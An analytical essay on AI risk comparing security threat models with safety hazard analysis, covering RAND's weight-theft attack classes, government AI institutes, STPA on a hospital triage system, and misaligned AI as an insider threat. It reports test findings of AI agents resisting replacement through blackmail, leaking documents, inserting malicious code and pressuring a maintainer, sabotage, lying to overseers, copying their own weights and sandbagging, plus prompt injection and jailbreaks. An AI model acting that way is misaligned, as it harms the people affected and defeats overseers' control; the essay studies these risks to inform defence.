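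A thief with the weights also escapes most of the developer's defences. Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 and close its accounts because the group was using Claude on Anthropic's own service. A developer cannot monitor or cut off someone who runs a stolen copy on her own computers, and it cannot take the copy back. The thief can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests and then make as many attempts as she likes.

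The standard analysis of this problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by RAND, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government. It examines how attackers might steal the weights of the most advanced models and what it would take to stop them. It identifies 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways in, and sorts them into nine categories. *Picking AI's Brain*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarises the first two as running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials, such as passwords. Running unauthorised code includes exploiting a flaw that the victim has not yet patched, or a "zero-day", which is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

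The remaining routes include attacking suppliers, entering physically, and bribing or coercing staff. RAND said in a newsletter that they range from simple confidence tricks to a military takeover. The researchers estimated how feasible each route would be for different kinds of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm of one of RAND's co-authors.

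The researchers divided attackers into five numbered classes by the resources behind a single operation. They also defined five security levels, each of which should probably stop the class with the same number.

| Class and security level | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
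| 2. Professional opportunists | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Foreign intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
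| 5. Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | A handful of operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several rows. An intelligence agency that tries stolen passwords on many companies at once, without caring which it gets into, may be running a class 2 operation, and the same agency could mount a class 5 operation against a single laboratory. The steps between classes are also uneven, with the budget growing tenfold between classes 3 and 4 and a hundredfold between classes 4 and 5.

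The levels give AI developers and policymakers a common vocabulary for threat models and security outcomes, as RAND intended. If a minister asks whether a laboratory could stop a crime syndicate, rather than whether it is "secure", the laboratory has to describe particular defences instead of just saying yes, and an outside team can test them.

### From a crime syndicate to its defences

A class 3 attack might involve ten professional criminals with a million dollars and six months. They send an engineer at an AI company a message that appears to come from the IT department, and capture her password. They log in as her and search the company's network for copies of the weights. They find one that a research team left on a poorly protected server after an experiment, and send it out slowly in pieces, disguised as ordinary traffic.

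RAND's researchers recommend interrupting this sequence at several points. The company should keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, so that no forgotten copy is left on a research server. It should give fewer people access, so that most stolen passwords can't be used to reach the weights. It should also harden the programs through which staff and customers use the model, so that these programs return answers but never the weights.

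Nevo and colleagues also recommend confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a processor is working on it, so an intruder who copies the machine's memory gets only encrypted data. Because any of these defences may fail, the company should build several layers and hire outside experts to attack them as a syndicate would. The company also needs a programme to detect insider threats, since class 3 includes disgruntled employees, who already have passwords and know where everything is.

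RAND's researchers thought that level 5, the security needed to stop the strongest states, was out of reach in 2024 and would take years of work, with help from national security agencies. It would involve, among other things, isolated networks and new hardware that lets people use a model without exposing its weights.

Nevo worried more about future models than about the models of the time. He told VentureBeat, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that models might plausibly have great national security importance within two years, for example because malicious actors could use them to develop biological weapons. In this view, models attract more capable thieves as they become more valuable, so a laboratory whose defences stay the same becomes less secure.

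### What developers and governments have done about weights

Some developers have adopted parts of this approach. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security with its Claude Opus 4 model, including two-person approval for certain kinds of access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limit works because weights are large. An intruder with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. At one-hundredth of that speed, copying it would take more than nine days, which would give the company more time to notice.

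Anthropic designed these measures mainly against criminal groups and other non-state attackers. It explicitly excluded the most sophisticated state operations and sophisticated insiders, so the protection corresponds roughly to RAND's class 3 without some insiders. Google DeepMind also refers to RAND's levels in its safety framework and recommends stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities.

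These commitments are voluntary, and outsiders know little about how well they work. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it does not require companies to meet any particular level of security for their model weights.

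Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from US companies, though he gives no evidence of a particular case. After the November 2026 elections, he proposed a law, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, that would make companies fix the problem before they train more powerful models. Even if no theft has occurred, the law would give companies a stronger reason to protect their weights, since a company now bears only part of the loss if a hostile state obtains its model.

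How much theft matters also depends on what thieves can get without stealing. Some developers publish their models' weights. If a published model is nearly as good as a secret one, stealing the secret one gives a thief perhaps a few months' advantage, and a syndicate might reasonably decide that this isn't worth its million dollars.

### People who don't need to steal anything

This approach works least well for threat actors who already have permission to use the model. Suppose the head of an AI company asks its most capable system, running without its usual safeguards, to find compromising information about the officials who regulate the company. Nobody has stolen the weights, which are still on the monitored servers, and level 5 security would protect against the chief executive no better than level 1. A government with lawful access to a model could misuse it in the same way.

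Security specialists can argue that insiders are adversaries too. NIST's list of threat sources covers individuals inside an organisation, and RAND put insiders in class 3. A company whose threat model included insider misuse would control how staff use the model as well as protect its files. It could log every staff request, have a second person approve any use without safeguards, and send the logs to someone outside the chain of command.

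Ranking risks by adversary works reasonably well when the adversary is a dishonest engineer. It is much less convincing for a chief executive or a minister, who may appoint the security staff and decide which threats they consider. Some measures against theft could even make this problem worse. Giving fewer people access to a company's best model reduces the number who could leak its weights, but also the number who would notice a colleague misusing them. The method can describe a powerful insider, but an organisation that uses it on its own leaders needs outside auditors, or a law, to make sure it acts on the findings.

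### Britain and America rename their institutes

Governments have increasingly organised their work on AI around adversaries. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

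How much changed in practice is less clear. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that other parts of his department already dealt with bias and discrimination (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The criminal misuse team was new, but the exclusions seem mostly to have confirmed an existing division of labour.

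Kyle also told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people who misuse them, and that Britain could not afford to ignore this. The institute has continued to study that possibility. In July 2026 it gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real projects or people, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

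No human attacker had told the agents to do any of this, and the investigators found no resulting harm. The figure of 10 in 122 does not indicate how often commercial products misbehave, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the new centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, and make voluntary agreements with companies to test their models.

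Lutnick had motives besides security. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and the U.S. Department of Commerce also told the centre to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A focus on demonstrable risks helps an agency make claims that others can check. It also suits a government that wants fewer rules, because harms that are slow, or that nobody has yet demonstrated, rank lower.

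The centre has since returned to harm without an attacker, this time drawing on cybersecurity. On 16 October 2026, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing ten voluntary practices for AI developers to handle what the agencies call control incidents. In these incidents, a highly capable agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies adapted established procedures for handling computer break-ins. A developer prepares, detects the behaviour, responds, recovers and reports, and confirms that the agents are contained before letting them resume work.

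By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Outsiders therefore have little idea how it divides its effort between hostile users and agents that exceed their instructions. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

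### The American order on early access

Trump signed the executive order on 2 June 2026. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the administration had been responding to new models, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that far outpaced people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Under the order, the government develops a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. Officials must also set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and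 distribute patches.

The purpose is to give defenders a head start. If a new model can find a flaw in the software that runs a water company's pumps, the government wants the company to install the patch before criminals get the model. This addresses a common fear among the specialists in IST's survey, that attackers will exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The White House also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It is less clear whom she could prosecute when an AI agent breaks in on its own initiative.

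The order is narrow as well as voluntary, and it rules out any compulsory licence for new models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote on X that the framework should cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", Federal News Network reported. He welcomed the cut in the review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, because companies could then take part without delaying a release. A model that deceived its developers but was no better than its predecessor at hacking would not qualify for the review. The order does not provide for studying that kind of failure, which leaves the work to the centre at the Commerce Department and to the companies.

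Officials finished the framework in August 2026 but did not release it, CBS News reported the following month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing those models with other governments. The secrecy is understandable if it is meant to keep a test away from adversaries, but it means outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold makes sense.

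The question about other governments matters to Britain. In September there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the AI Security Institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He would not treat the arrangement as permanent.

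A government that regards a powerful model as a strategic asset has a reason to restrict who sees it. That restriction can shut out an ally's scientists, who might have found a fault unrelated to any adversary. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it cannot insist on access.

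## The safety engineers' case: harm without an attacker

Safety engineers start with a harm they want to prevent and work back to everything that could cause it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients by urgency, and the harm is that someone having a heart attack waits two hours for a doctor. A hacker could cause the delay by altering the queue, but so could a loose sensor, training data that included few women, or a nurse who no longer checks the system's answers. Safety engineers would put all four on one list. Someone who began by asking who might attack the hospital would probably find only the hacker.

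### Which way the harm travels

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Security protects a system from its environment, especially from hostile people, while safety protects the environment, including people, nature and property, from the system. Threat modelling belongs to security, and Khlaaf argues that it suits AI badly because so much of the harm is done by the system to the people around it.

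Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm, and a risk as a hazard considered together with its probability and severity. A threat is a narrower security term for an undesirable event that can affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Since such an event can also lead to harm, she counts a threat as one kind of hazard. She therefore recommends using threat models inside a larger safety assessment. Starting with the threat model and adding the other hazards later is harder, because most of them have no attacker to describe.

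Lin and colleagues, by contrast, separate safety from security by intent. The two definitions often agree, but they conflict over misuse. If a criminal persuades a chatbot to help her plan an attack on a power station, Khlaaf's definition seems to make this a safety problem, because the harm passes from the system to the outside world. Lin and colleagues' definition makes it a security problem, because the criminal acts deliberately. Misuse, the danger that IST's respondents most often placed in their top three, therefore belongs to both fields, and a safety engineer who accepts Khlaaf's argument still has to think about attackers.

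Khlaaf also objects to some techniques that AI researchers have borrowed from security. Some have proposed paying people to report harmful AI behaviour, as software companies pay for reports of flaws, and ranking the reports with a security scoring scheme. She replies that the scores are subjective and rate individual vulnerabilities, when the harm may come from the design of the whole system. In cybersecurity, a "red team" stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but AI developers use "red teaming" to mean probing a model for harmful answers and then retraining it. Khlaaf would call that stress testing, and worries that the borrowed name gives customers false confidence.

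She is just as critical of developers who think a system is safe if it does what they intended. In her example, a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts sharply across traffic to reach its lane does what its designers intended but still endangers the driver behind.

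Safety engineers have their own difficulties with AI. They can measure how often a valve breaks, because parts wear out more or less at random. Software fails because of its design, and fails again whenever the same conditions return. Machine learning is harder still, because designers choose how a model is trained but don't decide what it learns. Khlaaf accepts that nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of many AI failures, and that engineers can't use some of their best software-checking tools on trained models.

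Khlaaf's remedy is to assess a system only for stated conditions of use, which engineers call its operational design domain. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Likewise, a hospital could assess its triage system for adults who arrive at one emergency department with a nurse on duty. In a sample entry, Khlaaf describes a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups, so it is more likely to miss a cancer in patients who aren't white. She rates this hazard "critical", the second of four levels of severity, and "probable", the second of five levels of frequency. The entry involves no attacker, and the classifier may be working as its developers built it.

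### From a loss back to its causes

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a more detailed way to work backwards. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that older methods divide a system into parts and examine how each might fail. They argue that these methods miss accidents in which every part does what its designers specified.

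Safety engineers cite the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were meant to detect landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but nobody had mentioned them in the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

In another example, a car rental company in Washington State fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the device and nobody could drive them off. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Someone who analysed only car theft would probably have approved of the device.

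The triage system can illustrate the four steps of STPA. Analysts begin by listing the losses that the people involved want to avoid, such as a death, an injury or a leak of medical records. They then identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that a patient who needs urgent treatment waits longer than is medically safe. "The AI makes an error" would be a bad choice of hazard because it names only one possible cause, and analysts may overlook the others. They then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as that urgent patients must see a doctor within the safe time.

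In the second step, analysts draw a control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Hospital managers set the rules for the AI system, which assigns priorities to patients, and nurses can override it. Doctors then see patients in the resulting order. Information flows back through blood-pressure readings, nurses' observations and medical records. Each controller, whether a person or a program, also has a picture of the situation, which may be wrong. The drawing can reveal a problem before anyone studies the AI model. For example, if no arrow runs from the waiting room back to the AI system, the system gets no update when a patient becomes sicker after arriving.

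The third step is to identify when each command could create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen, and the table applies them to the command "give this patient high priority".

| How the command can be unsafe | Example in the triage system |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | A patient is having a heart attack and the AI system leaves him at low priority |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The system gives high priority to a sprained ankle while sicker patients wait for the same doctor |
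| The controller gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The system raises a patient's priority only after a second reading, 40 minutes later |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The system lowers a patient's priority because a painkiller has slowed her pulse, although she is still in danger |

Leveson and Thomas consider these categories provably complete. But analysts still have to think of the situations in which a command would be dangerous, and a team that has never seen a painkiller mask an illness may miss that case.

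In the last step, analysts work out why an unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect. In the case of the man with the heart attack, the model's training data may have included too few patients with his symptoms. A sensor may have sent a wrong reading, or the correct reading may have arrived late. The system may have assigned the right priority but displayed it on a screen that nobody was watching. Each possible cause would need a different repair, and retraining the model would help with only the first.

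### Adding the attacker at the end

STPA-Sec, the security extension Leveson developed with William Young, uses the same method and adds deliberate actions in the final step. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with an aircraft whose automatic brakes do not engage on landing because the computer has not registered the touchdown. The wheels might have slid on a wet runway, or a sensor might have failed. To include security, analysts also ask whether an adversary could have forged, altered, blocked or intercepted the signal. In the triage system, they would list a forged blood-pressure reading alongside the loose sensor.

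This order has a practical advantage because a hospital knows much more about its own emergency department than about the criminals who might attack it. A nurse who rechecks every waiting patient's blood pressure after 30 minutes can catch a dangerous error without knowing whether it came from a loose sensor or a forged reading.

However, some protections, like the checksum in Lin and colleagues' example, work only against accidents. If the hospital checked only for medically impossible readings, it would catch many broken sensors, but an attacker would forge a plausible number. Analysts who consider attackers only at the end therefore have to re-examine the protections they chose earlier.

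*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises the method for neglecting concerns that matter for security but not for safety, such as data confidentiality, and for giving little guidance on information security. The criticism seems fair about where the method directs attention, though Leveson and Thomas list a leak of sensitive information among possible losses. A team can trace the causes of a leak like those of any other loss if it lists the leak at the start, but a team of doctors and safety engineers may not think to do so.

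Leveson and Thomas report that, in many comparisons, STPA found every causal scenario that older methods found, along with many others, and cost much less. Their claim needs independent support, because they developed or teach the method and cite presentations at MIT workshops as evidence. Researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the four steps to such models and allows an AI agent to be one of the controllers, alongside people, teams and ordinary programs.

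The lesson of the Mars lander also applies to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that the AIs in a system can create a hazard even when each one operates exactly as its developers trained it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives an example of a system-level constraint: safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A company could violate it by releasing a more capable model without improving its monitoring. The constraint is hard to enforce because the company must first know what the new model can do.

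### One hospital system, analysed both ways

Suppose two teams assess the triage system separately. The security team asks who might attack it. Its threat model includes extortionists who want to shut down the hospital's computers, a thief who wants medical records, a disgruntled employee, and a patient who wants to see a doctor sooner. The team examines the form where patients describe their symptoms, the referral letters the system reads, the hospital's network, and the company that supplies updates. The safety team starts with harm to patients and carries out the four steps of STPA without adding an adversary.

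| Event | In the threat model? | In the hazard analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionists shut the system down | Yes, with a motive and a likely route | Yes, as a loss of service, but without the extortionists |
| A patient hides an instruction to the AI in a referral letter | Yes | Probably not |
| A thief copies medical records without disturbing care | Yes | Not if the team listed only physical harm |
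| The system underrates an illness that was rare in its training data | No | Yes |
| Nurses stop questioning the system's priorities | No | Yes |
| A waiting patient gets worse and nobody takes a new reading | No | Yes, because the control structure lacks that feedback |

The security team knows how the extortionists could get in, so it can recommend which route to block. The safety team has the better plan for what happens next, because it has already worked out how staff would sort patients if the system stopped for any reason. But the safety team might not see why a thief would copy records in small amounts over several months, or how many versions of a hidden instruction a determined patient could try.

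The threat model would also leave out nurses who trust the system too much, unless the security team imagined an attacker who exploited their trust. Yet the nurses' behaviour can change the ranking of the risks. Suppose 1,600 urgent patients arrive each year and the system underrates one in 200 of them, or eight patients. If nurses notice six of these errors, two patients a year wait dangerously long. Suppose also that the hospital has a 1 in 20 chance each year of a crippling cyberattack that would dangerously delay 60 urgent patients. The expected harm from attack is then three patients a year, so attack ranks above error. If the nurses become less careful and notice only two of the eight errors, six patients a year wait dangerously long because of error, which then ranks above attack even though the threat from attackers is the same.

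Neither method supplies these numbers. Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave likelihood out of STPA and look for what could go wrong in the worst conditions. They can rank the results by how serious the losses are, but a serious loss with an improbable cause would still rank high. Khlaaf does multiply probability by severity, but leaves estimating the probability to future research. Safety engineers therefore have a stronger claim to a more complete list of dangers than to a more reliable ranking. A hospital that has listed only attacks may still need the longer list more urgently than a better ranking.

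### Security lists that include accidents

Not all security specialists begin with an attacker, as NIST's list of threat sources shows. Some also analyse an AI system's design much as a safety engineer would.

In January 2024 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) published a security analysis of large language models, the kind of AI model behind most chatbots. It identified 81 risks and highlighted the ten most important. The security company Duo's news service reported that the institute ranked "recursive pollution" first. This happens when a language model produces something false, someone publishes it on a website, and a developer later collects the page as training data. The next model learns the error and may repeat it on many more pages.

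Everyone in this sequence can be acting in good faith. The result resembles what happened when articles from the Pravda network entered Common Crawl, except that a propagandist intends readers to believe the falsehood. A developer who looks only for propaganda sites would miss an honest medical blog that had copied a wrong dose from a chatbot. Checking the dose against a reliable source would catch the error whether or not it was deliberate.

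The institute also emphasised that outsiders can see little of the models they use. Its head, Gary McGraw, counts 23 risks from treating a model as a black box and describes them as "screaming out for regulation". According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape Risks* (2024), users often do not know how a provider collected and cleaned its training data, and developers examine the data only superficially because there is so much of it. A hospital that buys a triage model may therefore be unable to tell whether an attacker has tampered with the training data or whether it included too few elderly patients.

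The institute's ranking is its own judgement about design and does not measure how often each problem causes harm. It is still significant that the analysis was written for heads of security and other practitioners, whose main job is to stop attackers.

Microsoft's taxonomies of AI failures also cover unintentional failures as well as intentional ones, and they include benign users, who have no wish to misuse a system. A father who describes his child's symptoms on the hospital's form in his second language would be a benign user. If the system misread an unusual phrase and underrated how sick the child was, the hospital would have to investigate a failure that no attacker caused.

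### Why a system that passes safety tests can fail under attack

Security researchers reply that attacks differ from other causes of harm because an attacker can trigger a rare fault on purpose. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this difference also affects how developers train a model.

To reduce accidents, developers usually adjust the model's settings θ to minimise the average loss over examples x of ordinary use:

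minimise over θ: average over x of loss(θ, x)

To resist attack, they try to minimise the greatest loss that an attacker can cause with any action a available to her:

minimise over θ: maximum over a of loss(θ, a)

Suppose one triage model makes a serious error for 1 in 1,000 ordinary patients, but 90 per cent of skilled attempts to manipulate it succeed. A second model makes a serious error for 2 in 1,000 patients, but only 10 per cent of such attempts succeed. A team that tests the models only on past patients would choose the one that is easier to manipulate.

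Qi and colleagues find this pattern in chatbots. Developers collect examples of harmful requests and train a model to refuse them, which works fairly well when people ask plainly. But by 2024 researchers had repeatedly shown that determined attackers could rephrase or disguise their requests until the model complied. In the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model, Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of the word "safety" and five of "security", none of the five about AI security. Word counts are crude, but these fit their complaint that developers described their defences without considering how attackers would respond.

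The same thing had happened in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage safety risks, yet in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to do so. The example weakens Khlaaf's suggestion that a broad safety assessment can absorb threat modelling. It can in principle, but assessors may leave out attackers unless explicitly required to consider them.

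Institutions often keep safety and security apart. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries, while the Pentagon's research agency ran a separate programme on deception of AI systems. In nuclear diplomacy, American officials found it easier to share safety technology than security technology, because security information could reveal weaknesses in their own defences. Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both, so negotiators had to spell out which they meant. Qi and colleagues expect similar confusion in talks on AI.

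Safety engineers propose that anyone managing AI risk should state two aims, preventing accidents and resisting attacks, and test for each separately. A hospital would report how often its triage system misjudges ordinary patients and how often skilled testers can manipulate it. Separate results prevent a good score on one test from hiding a bad score on the other. They also guard against dismissing useful safety measures, because a filter that a determined attacker can evade may still prevent many accidents.

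The two aims can conflict. Developers can train a model on manipulated inputs to make it harder to fool, but this often makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. If the hospital trained its triage model this way, the model might stop a few patients from jumping the queue but misjudge more patients who had described their symptoms honestly. The hospital could avoid this trade-off by leaving the model unchanged and having a nurse examine anyone whose high priority rests only on a typed description or a letter.

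## The case for treating a misaligned AI as the adversary

In both hospital analyses, the triage system was something an attacker might manipulate or that might fail. Some researchers would also list the most capable AI systems as attackers, because they worry that a misaligned system could act against its developers' intentions. They think such a system resembles an insider who uses legitimate access to harm the organisation that granted it, a threat security teams have long dealt with.

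### An insider who isn't a person

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as any person with authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. It defines an insider threat as the potential for that person to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". The definition covers both an engineer who sells secrets and a clerk who mistypes an address and emails a confidential document to a competitor.

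*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces such definitions to two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security, and argues that AI models in US government service now meet both. The military's GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users, and other models run on classified networks. Yet most insider-risk policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", so an agency may leave an AI agent unvetted even if it vets every clerk who reads the same files.

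CISA's 2026 update to its insider threat guide did not close this gap. The new material on AI deals with criminals who use AI to deceive employees, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice goes further by counting some actions by models as insider threats, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Its signatories must guard against a model that commits sabotage or copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

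Shah and colleagues call a misaligned AI the adversary even when training has taught it to "honestly believe" that its developer is wrong and that a harmful action is good.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar comparison with people. It describes the most dangerous human insiders as those who have sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. A hospital manager who believes her job is to shorten the average wait might let patients who can be treated quickly go ahead of sicker ones. A triage model trained to shorten the average wait could do the same.

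The survey also claims that no test before deployment can detect such a model. This is true by definition, because the survey's definition covers only agents that behave correctly during evaluation. The claim doesn't show how many misaligned models would pass, and researchers have seen a good deal of misbehaviour in tests.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

The best-known of these tests is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. Researchers placed models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them an ordinary business task and access to company email. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, and in others it adopted aims that clashed with the model's task. Some models responded by blackmailing an executive or leaking confidential documents, although nobody had told them to.

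The researchers wrote highly artificial scenarios that gave the model few other ways to complete its task or avoid replacement, and they left the compromising information where it would find it. Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in real use. The study shows that models can act this way under pressure, but it does not estimate how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

Pistillo and colleagues list other behaviour from research settings, including sabotage, lying to overseers and attempts by models to copy their own weights. They match these with categories from the insider-risk rules, so that a model that secretly sent classified files to a journalist, for example, would be responsible for a leak. They acknowledge that models may not behave this way outside adversarial tests, but they still call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff. That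 claim is too strong, because governments have decades of cases showing what human insiders do at work, while most of the evidence about models comes from situations that researchers built to provoke such behaviour.

### Rogue agents on OWASP's list

Software security practitioners have also adopted the idea. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, released a list of ten risks from AI agents on 9 December 2025, drawing on more than 100 experts. Many entries describe ways for an outsider to turn an agent against its owner, such as hidden instructions or false memories. The tenth is "rogue agents", which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

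The entry does not exclude outside attackers. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. Security vendor PointGuard AI's glossary entry *OWASP ASI10* focuses on how the agent acts once it has diverged, even if a break-in started the process.

Treating a misaligned AI as the adversary makes sense for the people who have to respond. If an agent starts deleting patients' records, the hospital must stop it without waiting to find out whether a criminal is behind it. The approach is less helpful for ranking threats by adversary, because it puts agents with a human attacker behind them in the same entry as agents without one.

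### Comparing a model with a human insider

Delaney and colleagues offer a way to test the comparison in their guide for AI companies on reporting the risks of models they use internally. The guide assesses both models and staff for means, motive and opportunity, all three of which are required for harm.

| | Evidence about an AI model | Evidence about an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Tests of its skill at software engineering and AI research | How much more the person could do with the company's internal models than with public ones |
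| Motive | Tests that tempt it to misbehave, past cheating on tasks, studies of its internal workings | Security vetting, records of past violations |
| Opportunity | Its tasks and permissions, and how closely the company monitors it | Access controls, logs, defences against manipulation by outsiders |

Means, or capability, is easier to measure in a model than in a human adversary. A developer can give a model thousands of tasks and repeat them after each update, whereas a foreign spy won't agree to be tested. The results can still underestimate the model's capability if testers prompt it poorly. Delaney and colleagues also warn of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms.

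Intent is much harder to assess. Even in people, security officers have to infer it, usually from behaviour and circumstances. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat*, a training sheet from the US defence department's IT agency, cites a report on known American spies in which 80 per cent had shown behaviour that raised security concerns and 25 per cent had been through a life crisis.

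Such signs are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose one of an agency's 10,000 employees is a spy, and 5 per cent of loyal employees behave in the same worrying ways. About 500 loyal people will show the signs, so even if the spy always shows them, a person who does has only about a 1 in 500 chance of being the spy. Officers have fewer clues about a model, which has no debts or divorce to investigate.

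A model may also have no stable intent to find. It can respond quite differently when a few words of its instructions change, and an aim it pursues during one task may disappear when the task ends. Some harm comes from pursuing the assigned aim too hard. John Scimone, Dell's chief security officer, says in The Indian Express' *‘AI agents are not inherently malicious but can be relentless’* that agents are very effective at finding ways to reach their objectives, which can have unintended consequences. An office chatbot told to answer every email by noon might send the customer list to anyone who asked for it.

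In RAND's study, a syndicate attacking from outside needs months and perhaps a million dollars to get in, but a company gives an AI agent its passwords on the first day. In the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, vulnerability is therefore close to one for everything the agent has permission to do. The company can limit those permissions, and Shah and colleagues expect this to be easier than with people because AI systems will probably do more specialised work. A triage system, for example, needs to read symptoms and set priorities but doesn't need to send email.

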